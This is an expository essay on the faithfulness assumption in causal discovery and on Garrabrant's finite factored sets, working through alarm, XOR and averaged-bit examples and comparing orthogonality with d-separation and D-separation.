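# The faithfulness assumption in causal discovery and Garrabrant's finite factored sets

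## What faithfulness assumes and what it makes possible

Causal discovery is the attempt to learn from data which variables influence which others. The usual way to find out is to run an experiment, such as giving a drug to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest. Often researchers can't run one because it would be too expensive or unethical, or because nobody controls the variable, so they have only records of what occurred together. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers have developed methods that draw causal conclusions from such records by checking which variables are statistically independent of each other.

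These methods need a premise that connects independence with causation. The best known and most disputed is the faithfulness assumption that every independence among the variables reflects the causal structure rather than a coincidence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines built a general theory of causal inference on it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). In 2021 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a different framework, finite factored sets, which represents the set of possible outcomes as a product of factors instead of using the usual causal graphs. It also uses independences to infer which variables come first, so some of the objections to faithfulness also apply to it.

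### Graphs and independence

Two variables X and Y are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, which means P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y) for all their values. They are independent given a third variable Z when this is true once Z is known, which means P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for all values of X, Y and Z.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X influences Y directly, not only through other variables in the graph. The arrows never form a cycle. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the variables reachable from X by following arrows forward.

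Three small graphs illustrate nearly all the ideas needed here. In a chain, X → Z → Y, striking a match heats the sulphur on its tip, and the heat lights the match. Striking and lighting are associated, but once we know how hot the tip became, knowing whether the match was struck gives no further information about whether it lit. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, one cause has two effects. Scheines's example in *An Introduction to Causal Inference* is smoking, which yellows the fingers and causes lung cancer. Stained fingers and cancer are associated in the whole population, but not among smokers alone or non-smokers alone.

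By contrast, in a collider, X → Z ← Y, conditioning on the common effect Z makes the independent causes X and Y dependent. For example, a car needs a charged battery and fuel to start, and knowing the state of one generally doesn't help us predict the other. But if the car won't start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

The d-separation rule extends this to graphs of any size. Spirtes and colleagues compare a path between two variables to a pipe and the nodes along it to valves. A node is open until we condition on it, unless it is a collider on the path, in which case it is closed until we condition on it or on one of its descendants. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if, when we condition on the set, every path between X and Y has at least one closed valve, whichever way the path's arrows point.

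### The Markov condition and its converse

Let G be the true causal graph over a set of variables V, and let P be their probability distribution. The Markov condition holds if every variable W in V is independent, given its parents, of every other variable that isn't its descendant. This means that once we know the direct causes of W, only its effects can give us more information about it. P is then the product of the terms P(W | parents of W), one for each variable, and every d-separation in G implies an independence in P.

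Spirtes and colleagues prove that the causal Markov condition must hold if each variable depends on its parents and some outside influence, and these outside influences are independent of each other. The condition requires the graph to include every common cause of its variables. Measured variables that meet this requirement are called causally sufficient.

For discovery, though, the Markov condition is nearly useless by itself. It turns missing arrows into independences but never requires any two variables to be dependent. A complete graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. For three variables, its factorization might be P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B), which equals P(A, B, C) by the rules of probability, whatever A, B and C are. Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that every complete graph is therefore compatible with every pattern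 of independence. For example, ten coins flipped in ten different cities satisfy the Markov condition with a graph in which each coin influences all the coins later in some ordering. There are 3,628,800 such graphs, one for each ordering.

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It holds if every conditional independence in P corresponds to a d-separation in G. When both conditions hold, G is a perfect map of P, meaning that the d-separations in G match the conditional independences in P exactly. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced d-separation, calls the assumption "stability" because an independence that comes from the graph's structure survives any change in the strength of the influences.

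Neither logic nor the concept of a cause guarantees this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) treats faithfulness as a methodological principle, a preference for structures that imply an observed independence over structures that merely permit it. Scheines defends it similarly, arguing that scientists distrust a theory that can explain a regularity only if its parameters happen to take particular values. That is a reasonable default, but it does not establish how often exceptions occur. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists several kinds of exception, including deterministic relations and causal paths whose effects cancel.

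### An alarm with two causes

Suppose two events A and B each occur with probability 0.5, independently of each other. An alarm C rings with probability 0.9 if at least one of them occurs and with probability 0.1 if neither does. The causal graph is the collider A → C ← B, and the joint probabilities are these:

| A | B | Alarm rings | Alarm silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.225 | 0.025 |
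| yes | no | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| no | yes | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| no | no | 0.025 | 0.225 |

A and B are independent, since each of the four rows sums to 0.25. The alarm rings with probability 0.7, and when it does, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. If we then learn that B occurred, the probability of A falls back to 0.225/0.45 = 0.5, because B is enough to explain the alarm. If we instead learn that B did not occur, it rises to 0.225/0.25 = 0.9. So A and B are dependent given C.

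Suppose a researcher has this table, with no sampling error, but does not know the graph. The PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, recovers the graph as follows.

1. Draw an undirected line between every pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. A and B are independent, so delete the line A–B and record the set that separated them, here the empty set. The alarm rings with probability 0.9 when A occurs and 0.5 when it does not, so A–C stays, and by symmetry so does B–C.
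3. Test the surviving pairs given one neighbouring variable. If B occurred, A makes no difference to the alarm, which rings with probability 0.9 either way. If B did not occur, A moves that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Conditional independence must hold at every value of B, so A and C are dependent given B and the line stays. The same goes for B and C given A. No variable has enough neighbours for a larger test.
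4. Find each place where two lines meet and their outer ends have no line between them. Here that is A–C–B. If the middle variable is missing from the recorded set, point both arrows at it. C is not in the empty set, so the result is A → C ← B.

In larger graphs, a last step directs any remaining undirected line if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. This example has no undirected lines left.

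This procedure uses faithfulness twice. The second step needs it to delete the line A–B, because the Markov condition allows an arrow between independent variables. Zhang and Spirtes call this part of the assumption adjacency-faithfulness: variables with an arrow between them are dependent given any set of the others. Keeping the lines A–C and B–C requires only the Markov condition. If there were no arrow between A and C, that condition would make them independent given either the empty set or B, and the tests found them dependent in both cases. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

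The fourth step uses faithfulness a second time. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, faithfulness would make A and B dependent when we don't condition on C. They are independent, so C must be a collider. We could reach the same conclusion without faithfulness by also testing A and B given C. In a chain or a fork, the Markov condition would make them independent in that test, but the table shows that they are dependent. Zhang and Spirtes build such extra tests into a variant they call Conservative PC, which leaves a triple undirected when the tests conflict. They also prove that, given the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness, any failure of the orientation part of faithfulness is detectable from the independences alone. The alarm example therefore needs faithfulness only to justify deleting the line.

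### The graphs that faithfulness removes

Seven graphs over A, B and C satisfy the Markov condition with the alarm table, namely the collider and the six complete graphs. (Scheines counts nine for the same pattern, which is right if the two cyclic triangles are included.) Two of the six complete graphs are the collider with an extra arrow, A → B or B → A. The minimality condition, which is weaker than faithfulness, rules out these two because the Markov condition would still hold without the extra arrow.

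The other four complete graphs pass that test. One of them is A → C → B with an added arrow A → B, so that A acts on the alarm and both A and the alarm act on B. This graph produces the eight numbers in the table with the following probabilities. A occurs with probability 0.5. The alarm rings with probability 0.9 if A occurs and 0.5 if it does not. If A occurs, B follows with probability 0.5 whether or not the alarm rings; if A does not occur, B follows with probability 0.9 after a ring and 0.1 after silence. Without A, the probability of B is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as with A, so A and B are independent although A influences B along two paths. Removing any of the three arrows would make the graph imply an independence that the table contradicts, so the graph satisfies minimality and only faithfulness rules it out.

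No amount of data on these three variables could distinguish this graph from the collider, since the two produce the same distribution. But they respond differently to small changes. In the second graph, if the chance of a ring without A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of B without A becomes 0.58 while the probability with A remains 0.5, so A and B are no longer independent. In the collider graph, A and B stay independent whatever the alarm's probabilities are. Assuming faithfulness means betting that the independence in the table is robust, as it is in the collider graph. Defenders of the assumption add that exact balances have probability zero under ordinary assumptions about the parameters, though this argument has its own difficulties.

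We assume faithfulness so that we can infer the order of events, and we would not need it if we already knew that order. If A and B both precede C, the only graphs left are the collider and the collider with an extra arrow, and the minimality condition rules out the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pearl's general theorem that, with a known time order, no hidden common causes and no outcome of probability zero, the Markov and minimality conditions determine a unique graph.

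Faithfulness also makes the search faster. An exhaustive search would test each pair of variables given every subset of the others. With 37 variables of three values each, as Spirtes and colleagues note, a test that conditions on all the rest involves 3^35 distinct states, most of which would never turn up in any sample. PC avoids most such tests because it deletes a line at the first independence it finds and afterwards conditions only on the remaining neighbours. This is safe only if no deletion removes a real arrow, since one wrong deletion can make the output wrong about many other pairs of variables. In an example from the same book, a single arrow joins two clusters of variables, and one coincidental independence leads PC to cut it. The output then makes every variable in one cluster independent of every variable in the other, which contradicts nearly all the data. *The three faces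 of faithfulness* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2016) counts the gain in speed and reliable answers from smaller samples as separate roles of the assumption. Without any faithfulness assumption, no algorithm converges to the truth for every possible causal model, and *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (Lin and Zhang, 2020) starts from this fact.

### What remains open

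Even with a perfect map, several graphs may fit equally well. The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply only that X and Y are independent given Z, so PC would return X–Z–Y without arrowheads. Two graphs have the same independences exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no line between them. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) write in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that faithfulness makes it possible to identify the class of graphs with the same independences, rather than the single true graph. The alarm graph can be identified because it is the only member of its class.

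The example also assumes no hidden causes. If A and C, or B and C, might share an unmeasured cause, Scheines finds ten graphs that fit the same pattern. C doesn't influence A or B in any of them. So the researcher could still conclude that silencing the alarm wouldn't prevent either event, but could no longer conclude that either event sets off the alarm.

With only two variables, the method can determine almost nothing about direction. Suppose the researcher has records of A and C and has never heard of B. One description starts with A, which occurs with probability 0.5, and the alarm rings with probability 0.9 if A occurs and 0.5 if it doesn't. Another starts with the alarm, which rings with probability 0.7, and A occurs with probability 0.64 if the alarm rings and 0.17 if it doesn't. Both give the same joint distribution, and neither A → C nor C → A implies any independence, so both graphs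 are faithful. The record of B settled the direction. Spirtes and colleagues prove that some further variable could always do this for graphs with the same independences, provided that it exists and someone can measure it.

Other assumptions can sometimes stand in for the third variable. If two variables are continuous, the influence is linear, and the noise does not follow a bell curve, their joint distribution is enough to determine which causes the other. For discrete variables like A and C, with no restriction on the form of the influence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that the distribution determines only the class of graphs with the same independences. For two dependent variables, that class includes graphs with the arrow in either direction.

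## Two binary variables: inferring which comes first

The alarm example began with three columns of data, and somebody had already decided what they should record. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that causal discovery always starts this way. Pearl's method takes a joint distribution and a list of variables, and the list is itself an assumption about how the world divides up. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for instance, may reason well from then on about the wrong variables. Garrabrant made the same complaint in the talk that introduced his framework, MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), where he accused Pearl of "kind of cheating". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he worked.)

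Garrabrant's method starts with only a finite set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Every way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. This gives the researcher more independences to test, and in some cases these show which of two binary variables comes first, which a causal graph over the same two variables can't do.

### Partitions, factors and histories

Two bits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A partition divides these outcomes into non-overlapping parts, and each part corresponds to one answer to a question about the outcome. "What is the first bit?" gives the parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and "Are the bits equal?" gives {00, 11} and {01, 10}. The four outcomes have fifteen partitions, and a data table with one column for each bit represents only two of them.

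A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. Each factor needs at least two parts. The first bit and the second bit form a factorization. The first bit and the question "Is it 00?" do not, because no outcome starts with 1 and is also 00. Garrabrant lists the four factorizations of a four-element set:

- a single factor with the parts {00}, {01}, {10} and {11}
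- {00, 01}, {10, 11} with {00, 10}, {01, 11}: the first bit and the second bit
- {00, 01}, {10, 11} with {00, 11}, {01, 10}: the first bit and whether the bits are equal
- {00, 10}, {01, 11} with {00, 11}, {01, 10}: the second bit and whether the bits are equal

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one such factorization. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant describes the factors as independent sources of randomness.

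The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. In the second factorization, the history of the second bit contains only the second bit. In the third, it contains both factors, since we need to know the first bit and whether the two bits are equal. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if X's history is contained in Y's, and strictly before if Y's history is larger. MIRI's transcript of the talk compares a history to the past light cone of a point in spacetime. The past light cone of an earlier point lies inside that of a later one.

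### One table, three tests

Let X and V be independent bits with P(X = 1) = 0.3 and P(V = 1) = 0.2. Let Y be X XOR V, which is 1 when X and V differ and 0 when they agree. Y is then a copy of X that noise flips one time in five. A researcher who records only X and Y gets this table:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

X and Y are dependent, since Y is 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. PC would draw a line between X and Y without giving it a direction, as with the records of A and the alarm without B.

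Garrabrant also tests X against X XOR Y, which is a partition of the four outcomes like any other. X XOR Y is 1 with probability 0.14/0.70 = 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 when X is 1, so the two are independent. Y and X XOR Y are not independent, because X XOR Y is 1 with probability about 0.10 when Y is 0 and about 0.37 when Y is 1. We can therefore describe Y as a copy of X with a single error rate, but we would need two error rates to describe X as a copy of Y.

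Only these three tests matter here. Two variables can be independent only if there is an outcome for every combination of their values. So if all four outcomes are possible, only partitions into two pairs can be independent of each other, and there are three such partitions.

The researcher can recover V from the data, because V = X XOR Y. Suppose that X and V are orthogonal in some factored set. It follows that X is strictly before Y:

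1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V have no factor in common, so all of X's history must be in Y's. X is therefore before Y.
3. By the same argument with X and V exchanged, all of V's history is in Y's as well.
4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history and not in X's, so Y's history is larger.

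### From independence to orthogonality

The proof assumes orthogonality, which is a property of the structure, but the table shows only independence, which is a property of the probabilities. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects the two. In a probability distribution on a factored set, each factor has its own probabilities, and the probability of an element is the product of its probabilities under each factor. The theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every such distribution. The conditional case needs a stricter definition of history. Orthogonality plays the same role in factored sets as d-separation in causal graphs.

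Garrabrant proves it with polynomials, treating the probabilities of X = 0 and X = 1 as unknowns p and q, and those of V = 0 and V = 1 as unknowns r and s. Each event then has a polynomial with one term for each of its elements. The polynomial is (p + q)(r + s) for the whole set, q(r + s) for X = 1, (p + q)s for V = 1, and qs for X = 1 and V = 1 together. Independence requires the product of the first and last polynomials to equal the product of the middle two. Here both products are qs(p + q)(r + s), whatever the probabilities are.

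X and Y, however, are not orthogonal. The event Y = 1 has the polynomial qr + ps, and the event that both X = 1 and Y = 1 has qr. After we cancel common factors, independence requires pr = ps, which holds only if X is always 1 or V is evenly split.

The harder direction of the theorem starts from independence in every distribution. The two sides of the independence equation are then equal for all positive values of the unknowns, so they are the same polynomial. Polynomials break up into irreducible ones in only one way, as whole numbers do into primes. The polynomial of the whole set breaks up into one sum for each factor, here p + q and r + s. Each of these sums must therefore divide the polynomials of all the values of one variable or all those of the other. A variable whose polynomials are all divisible by a factor's sum doesn't depend on that factor, so no factor can be in both histories.

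But the theorem is about all distributions, and a table of data gives only one. To infer that X and V are orthogonal from their independence in this table, we have to assume that the independence isn't an accident of these particular probabilities, which is the same kind of assumption as faithfulness.

### Why every model must agree

The process behind a table may have more parts than the researcher can observe. Garrabrant therefore models it with a factored set and a function that assigns an observable outcome to each element, rather than factoring the set of observed outcomes itself. Several elements may have the same outcome.

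One model of event A and the alarm C, without B, has three factors: whether A occurs, whether the alarm would ring if A occurred, and whether it would ring if A didn't. These give eight elements, which the function reduces to four outcomes by dropping what the alarm would have done in the case that didn't occur. A's history contains one factor and C's contains all three, so A is strictly before C. Rohin Shah (2021) builds the same kind of model for rain and a wet sidewalk in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*.

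A second model reverses the order, putting C strictly before A. It starts with the alarm and adds one factor for whether A occurred if the alarm rang and another for whether A occurred if it was silent. With the right probabilities, both models produce the same table, and none of the three tests on that table finds an independence that could rule out either model. The method, like PC, therefore gives no order for A and C.

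Garrabrant collects the known facts in an orthogonality database, which lists pairs of variables that must be orthogonal given some third variable and pairs that must not be. He infers that X is strictly before Y only if X is strictly before Y in every model that satisfies the database. We can't check all these models one by one, because if there is one, we can make infinitely many more by adding factors that the function ignores. New entries in the database can only remove models, so they never overturn an earlier conclusion.

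The XOR case needs one entry saying that X is orthogonal to V and another saying that V is not orthogonal to itself. The second entry requires that V is not constant. We can still build a reversed model that matches the table, in which Y is 1 with probability 0.38, and X is then 1 with probability 0.63 if Y is 1 and 0.10 if Y is 0. But X and V both depend on all three factors in this model, so it violates the first entry. Faithfulness excluded the graph A → C → B with the extra arrow A → B for the same reason.

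Garrabrant's second example adds a bit Z that depends on the first two bits only through Y. PC would return X–Y–Z without arrowheads. When tests on V are included, X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z in every model. He shows that the database is consistent by giving a model with twelve elements for the eight outcomes. Its third factor has three values, which amount to setting Z to 0, setting Z to 1, and copying Y to Z.

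### Blue and grue

Garrabrant takes the XOR result to be about concepts as well as time. His example adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the digit and the colour chosen independently. The symbol is "grue" if it is either green and 0 or blue and 1, and "bleen" otherwise. People who grew up with these words could define green as "grue and 0, or bleen and 1", so logic alone gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to theirs.

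The statistics can give one. If 30% of the symbols are green, 20% are 1s, and colour is independent of the digit, then colour and grueness have the same joint distribution as X and Y above, and colour is strictly before grueness. Garrabrant takes this as a formal version of the intuition that colour is the more primitive concept. But the result depends on which pair is independent. If grueness and the digit were independent, and colour was not independent of either, the method would rank grueness first.

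### Earlier methods for two variables

In the talk, Garrabrant says that his approach can infer some basic temporal facts that Pearl's cannot. He says the reverse is also true, and attributes this to Pearl's extra assumptions about the variables. The first claim is right for a graph with only X and Y as nodes. But a researcher who thought of adding V as a third column could run PC on all three. PC would find X and V independent and the other pairs dependent, and would return the collider X → Y ← V. The advantage of Garrabrant's method here is that it includes V without the researcher having to add it.

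Others had considered it before. In 2011 Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf published a method for discrete data that models one variable as a function of the other plus noise, and prefers the direction in which the noise is independent of the cause. The method allows values that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. With only two values, this kind of addition is XOR. The noise in Y is then X XOR Y, so the test for X → Y is whether X is independent of X XOR Y, which is the test Garrabrant uses. In 2017 Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens used algebraic geometry to work out which joint distributions of two binary variables can come from which causal structures, including structures where the noise is not additive.

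In *Factored Space Models*, a reformulation of the theory, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) credit an earlier discovery method that uses independence between functions of variables, and note that it covers only two binary variables. The idea of inferring a direction from two binary variables therefore predates 2021. The newer framework applies to any finite number of discrete variables, and its conclusion holds for every model in which X and V are orthogonal, without assuming additive noise.

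### What "before" means

A reader of the talk's transcript questioned whether this relation has much to do with time or causation. Suppose ten envelopes contain numbers. Alice looks into three of them, and Bob looks into all ten. If the envelopes are the factors, what Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows. This is still true if Bob opened all ten first and then told Alice three of the numbers, even though her knowledge then came later and from him.

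Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of time rather than causality. He maintained that Alice's information comes before Bob's, and that a variable is nothing more than its information. He made the same point to Filan, saying that if X and X′ are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y is "looking at".

"X is strictly before Y" is a weaker claim than an arrow from X to Y, and the difference can matter to someone planning an experiment. Suppose X is a lamp that always shows the state of a hidden switch, and only the switch acts on Y. The table for X and Y is the same as if X itself acted on Y, and X is still strictly before Y, but smashing the lamp would leave Y unchanged. This can happen only if the lamp copies the switch perfectly. If the lamp sometimes failed at random, X would no longer be independent of X XOR Y, and the method would yield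 no conclusion.

This order does have a definite meaning in terms of relevance, because Garrabrant proves that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Anything useless for finding out what Bob knows is also useless for finding out what Alice knows. In some systems this order also matches the order of events in time. The example in MIRI's transcript is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its eight neighbours'. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, the history of a cell's state contains nine of them after one step and twenty-five after two, so the state after one step is strictly before the state after two.

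### Decidability and use on data

Garrabrant left open whether any procedure can always decide if a given order follows from a given database. A search through models can refute a proposed order by finding a counterexample, but it may run forever unless there is a limit on how large the models need to be. A search for proofs like the one above can confirm an order, but he had no guarantee that it would find every order that holds. The question still seems to be open. The index of posts on *Finite Factored Sets* at LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, lists several extensions of the theory up to November 2025, including Matthias Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), but none appears from its title to give a decision procedure.

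No title in the index mentions an analysis of real data, though some posts work through toy examples. Shah wrote in September 2021 that the theory's intended application, causal inference with variables a machine has learned itself, had not got beyond a few examples. A trial with two binary variables would be easy, since it takes three independence tests. But the number of partitions rises from 15 for two binary variables to 4,140 for three and more than ten billion for four. PC can skip most of its tests, whereas Garrabrant lists fast inference among the problems he has yet to solve.

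## An average and its parts: deterministic relations

Once every partition counts as a variable, many variables are exact functions of others. In the XOR example, any two of X, Y and V determine the third. Garrabrant says this is why he doesn't simply run Pearl's methods on the full list of partitions. As Pearl presents them in the early chapters of *Causality*, those methods cannot infer the order of such variables, at least without data from interventions. Ordinary data sets have the same problem if they contain a total along with its parts, or the same quantity in two units. Faithfulness can then fail whatever the probabilities are, whereas in the alarm example it failed only because particular probabilities made the paths balance.

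### Two bits and their mean

Let X1 and X2 be independent bits and let M be their mean, which is 0, ½ or 1. Let Z = M + E be a noisy reading of M, where the error E is independent of the bits and is 0 with probability 0.8 and ½ or −½ with probability 0.1 each. This is a small version of an example in the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. If we treat the two bits as one variable X with the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, the obvious causal graph is the chain X → M → Z.

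- X and Z are independent given M. If M is ½, the bits may be 01 or 10, but Z is ½ + E in both cases. If M is 0 or 1, only one value of X is possible.
- M and Z are independent given X. Once we know both bits we know M, so the reading can't tell us anything more about it.
- Z depends on both X and M. It is 1 with probability 0.8 if both bits are 1, and never if both are 0.

The chain implies the first independence but not the second, because no set of variables d-separates two nodes with an arrow between them. The chain is therefore unfaithful. No other causal graph is faithful either, because d-separation always obeys the intersection axiom: if Z is d-separated from X given M, and from M given X, then Z is d-separated from both without conditioning on anything.

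To see why, suppose there were an open path from Z to X or M with nothing conditioned on. Such a path has no colliders. Suppose it reaches X first. The stretch from Z to X does not contain M, so conditioning on M does not block it, and Z is not d-separated from X given M. The same argument applies with X and M swapped if the path reaches M first. A perfect map would thus have to d-separate Z from both X and M, and by the Markov condition Z would be independent of both, which is false.

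Probabilities obey the intersection axiom if no combination of values has probability zero. The two independences together mean that P(Z | X = x) = P(Z | M = m) whenever x and m can occur together. If every x could occur with every m, all these distributions would be the same, and Z would depend on neither X nor M. But 00 occurs only with a mean of 0, and 11 only with a mean of 1, so the equations don't force Z to have the same distribution for different values of M.

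PC starts with the lines X–M, X–Z and M–Z, and its unconditional tests delete none of them. It then deletes X–Z because X and Z are independent given M, and M–Z because M and Z are independent given X. Only X–M is left. Z has no lines, so the output implies that the reading carries no information about the mean. Recording the two bits in separate columns only delays the mistake, because M–Z survives every test given one variable but is deleted in the test given both bits. Conservative PC makes the same mistake because adjacency-faithfulness fails here.

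Knowing the order of events does not help either. The theorem that a known time order determines the graph assumes that no outcome has probability zero, but several do in this example. With the order X, M, Z, both X → M → Z and M ← X → Z satisfy the Markov and minimality conditions. Zhang and Spirtes (2011) show that the true graph can violate even the minimality condition when relations are deterministic. For example, if Z responded directly to both X and M, the graph would still satisfy the Markov condition without the arrow M → Z.

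### Histories when something is known

A factored set for this example has three factors, X1, X2 and E. To test the two conditional independences, we need the stricter definition of history for cases where we already know that some event C occurred. A set of factors generates a variable given C if it meets two requirements:

1. Within C, the values of these factors determine the variable.
2. Within C, every possible combination of their values can occur with every possible combination of the other factors' values.

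The conditional history is the smallest set that meets both conditions. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if their conditional histories share no factor, whatever value the third variable takes.

The second requirement matters when M is ½. X1 still determines itself, but X1 = 0 now occurs only with X2 = 1. The history of X1 given M = ½ therefore contains both bits, as it should, since learning one bit now reveals the other. These are the histories of all three variables:

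| Variable | Nothing known | M = ½ | M = 0 or M = 1 | X known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X1, X2 | X1, X2 | none | none |
| M | X1, X2 | none | none | none |
| Z | X1, X2, E | E | E | E |

X and Z share no factor in either column where we know M, so they are orthogonal given M. M and Z share no factor in the last column, so they are orthogonal given X. When we know nothing, Z shares both bits with X and with M. The factored set is therefore a perfect map for X, M and Z, and no causal graph can be a perfect map for them.

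M and X have the same history in the first column, so each is before the other and neither is strictly before, even though we calculate M from X. M's partition is coarser than X's, which shows that M is a function of X and not the reverse, but the framework doesn't treat this as a difference in time. That seems right for the paper's example of a gas, whose temperature is a function of its particles' energies and doesn't come later than they do. A single bit, however, is strictly before M.

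### Causal graphs as a special case

Garrabrant and colleagues compare independence, d-separation and orthogonality by the rules that each obeys. All three obey four basic rules, for instance that whatever is independent of a pair is independent of each member. They differ on two others, intersection and composition. (Composition means that whatever is independent of Y and of Z separately is independent of the two together.)

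| Rule | Independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four basic rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | no | yes | no |
| Composition | no | yes | yes |

Orthogonality can represent the mean and its parts because it does not have to obey intersection.

The paper also gives a method for turning any causal graph into a factored set. As in the three-factor model of A and the alarm, each node gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values. The alarm graph gets one factor for A, one for B and four for C. These six binary factors give 64 elements, though there are only eight observable outcomes. The history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors, the nodes that lead to it along arrows.

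A distribution satisfies the Markov condition for the graph exactly when the translated factored set can produce it. Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when they are orthogonal given the third in the factored set, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second. So if a graph is a perfect map of some distribution, its translation is also a perfect map of that distribution.

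The converse is false. The formal proof uses a variable that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and a second variable that indicates whether the first is above 0. The second is independent of itself given the first, but no graph can d-separate a node from itself by conditioning on a different node. This proof works only if we allow tests of a variable against itself. Textbooks usually define d-separation only for disjoint sets of nodes, and under that definition a single arrow between the two variables is a perfect map. The example of the mean needs no such test and is more convincing.

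All this assumes finitely many outcomes. Matthias Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* extends histories to infinitely many factors and to continuous variables. An exact value of a continuous variable normally has probability zero, so Mayer defines the histories for all values at once, rather than separately for each value, and ignores differences that have probability zero. He also has to strengthen the second requirement so that the factors in the set are actually independent of the remaining factors given what we know.

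Mayer shows with a counterexample that the old requirement is too weak. The example has two continuous factors and a variable Z whose value leaves four possible outcomes, the corners of a rectangle. Every remaining value of one factor can occur with every remaining value of the other, as the finite definition requires. But for one choice of parameters, the corners have probabilities in the ratio 16:16:16:15, so learning the value of one factor slightly changes the odds for the other.

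Mayer applies the theory to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents and its own background variable. Suppose V1 and V2 are real numbers and V1 is orthogonal to V1 + V2. The argument from the XOR example then works with ordinary addition, and V1 must be an ancestor of V2. The proof assumes that no variable is an exact function of its parents, which excludes M. M must be excluded because its history is contained in X's although M is not a cause of X.

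### Earlier answers within graphs

In the introduction to the 2021 paper, Garrabrant argues from the choice of variables and from determinism, not from faithfulness, and discusses no work on causal inference except Pearl's. The 2024 paper describes the problem as a conflict between the Markov condition and faithfulness, and cites Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines for those conditions.

Spirtes and colleagues had made the same point in their 1993 book, in a section that introduces determinism as another way faithfulness can fail. In one of their examples, similar to the mean example, A determines B and B determines C, so B and C are independent given A, and A and C are independent given B.

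That section builds on D-separation, with a capital D, which Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published in 1990. Verma and Pearl had already described a forerunner in *Causal Networks* (1988). A set of variables functionally determines a node if the node is in the set, or if the node is an exact function of its parents and the set functionally determines all those parents. D-separation works like d-separation, except that a node functionally determined by the variables we condition on closes a path even if we haven't conditioned on the node itself.

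D-separation, as defined in 1990, covers the example of the mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation does not. The only path between M and Z is the arrow M → Z. X determines M, so conditioning on X closes this path at M. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) sets out the 1990 definition and proves it equivalent to two others. In all three, a path is closed if the conditioning set functionally determines one of its ends. The example with A, B and C in the 1993 book also requires this reading. The 2024 claim would be correct only if a determined node at the end of a path did not close it.

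Ross Shachter's test in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (1991) gives the same answer. For each deterministic node outside the conditioning set, we replace the arrows leaving it with arrows from its parents, then check for separation. When we test M and Z given X, the chain becomes M ← X → Z, and X separates M from Z. When we test X and Z given M, the chain stays as it is, and M separates X from Z. In *Bayes-Ball* (1998), Shachter calls a node like M "effectively observed" once we know its parents.

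The paper's broader claim, that D-separation misses some independences, is correct. The 1990 rule uses the fact that M is a function of the two bits, but not which function it is. When M is the mean, we can work out X1 from M and X2, so given those two, X1 is independent of everything, including a noisy copy of itself. If M were the larger of the two bits, we couldn't work out X1 when M and X2 were both 1. D-separation implies only independences that hold for both functions, so it doesn't imply this one. Mayer describes this as leaving the functions "in general position", whereas a factored set specifies them.

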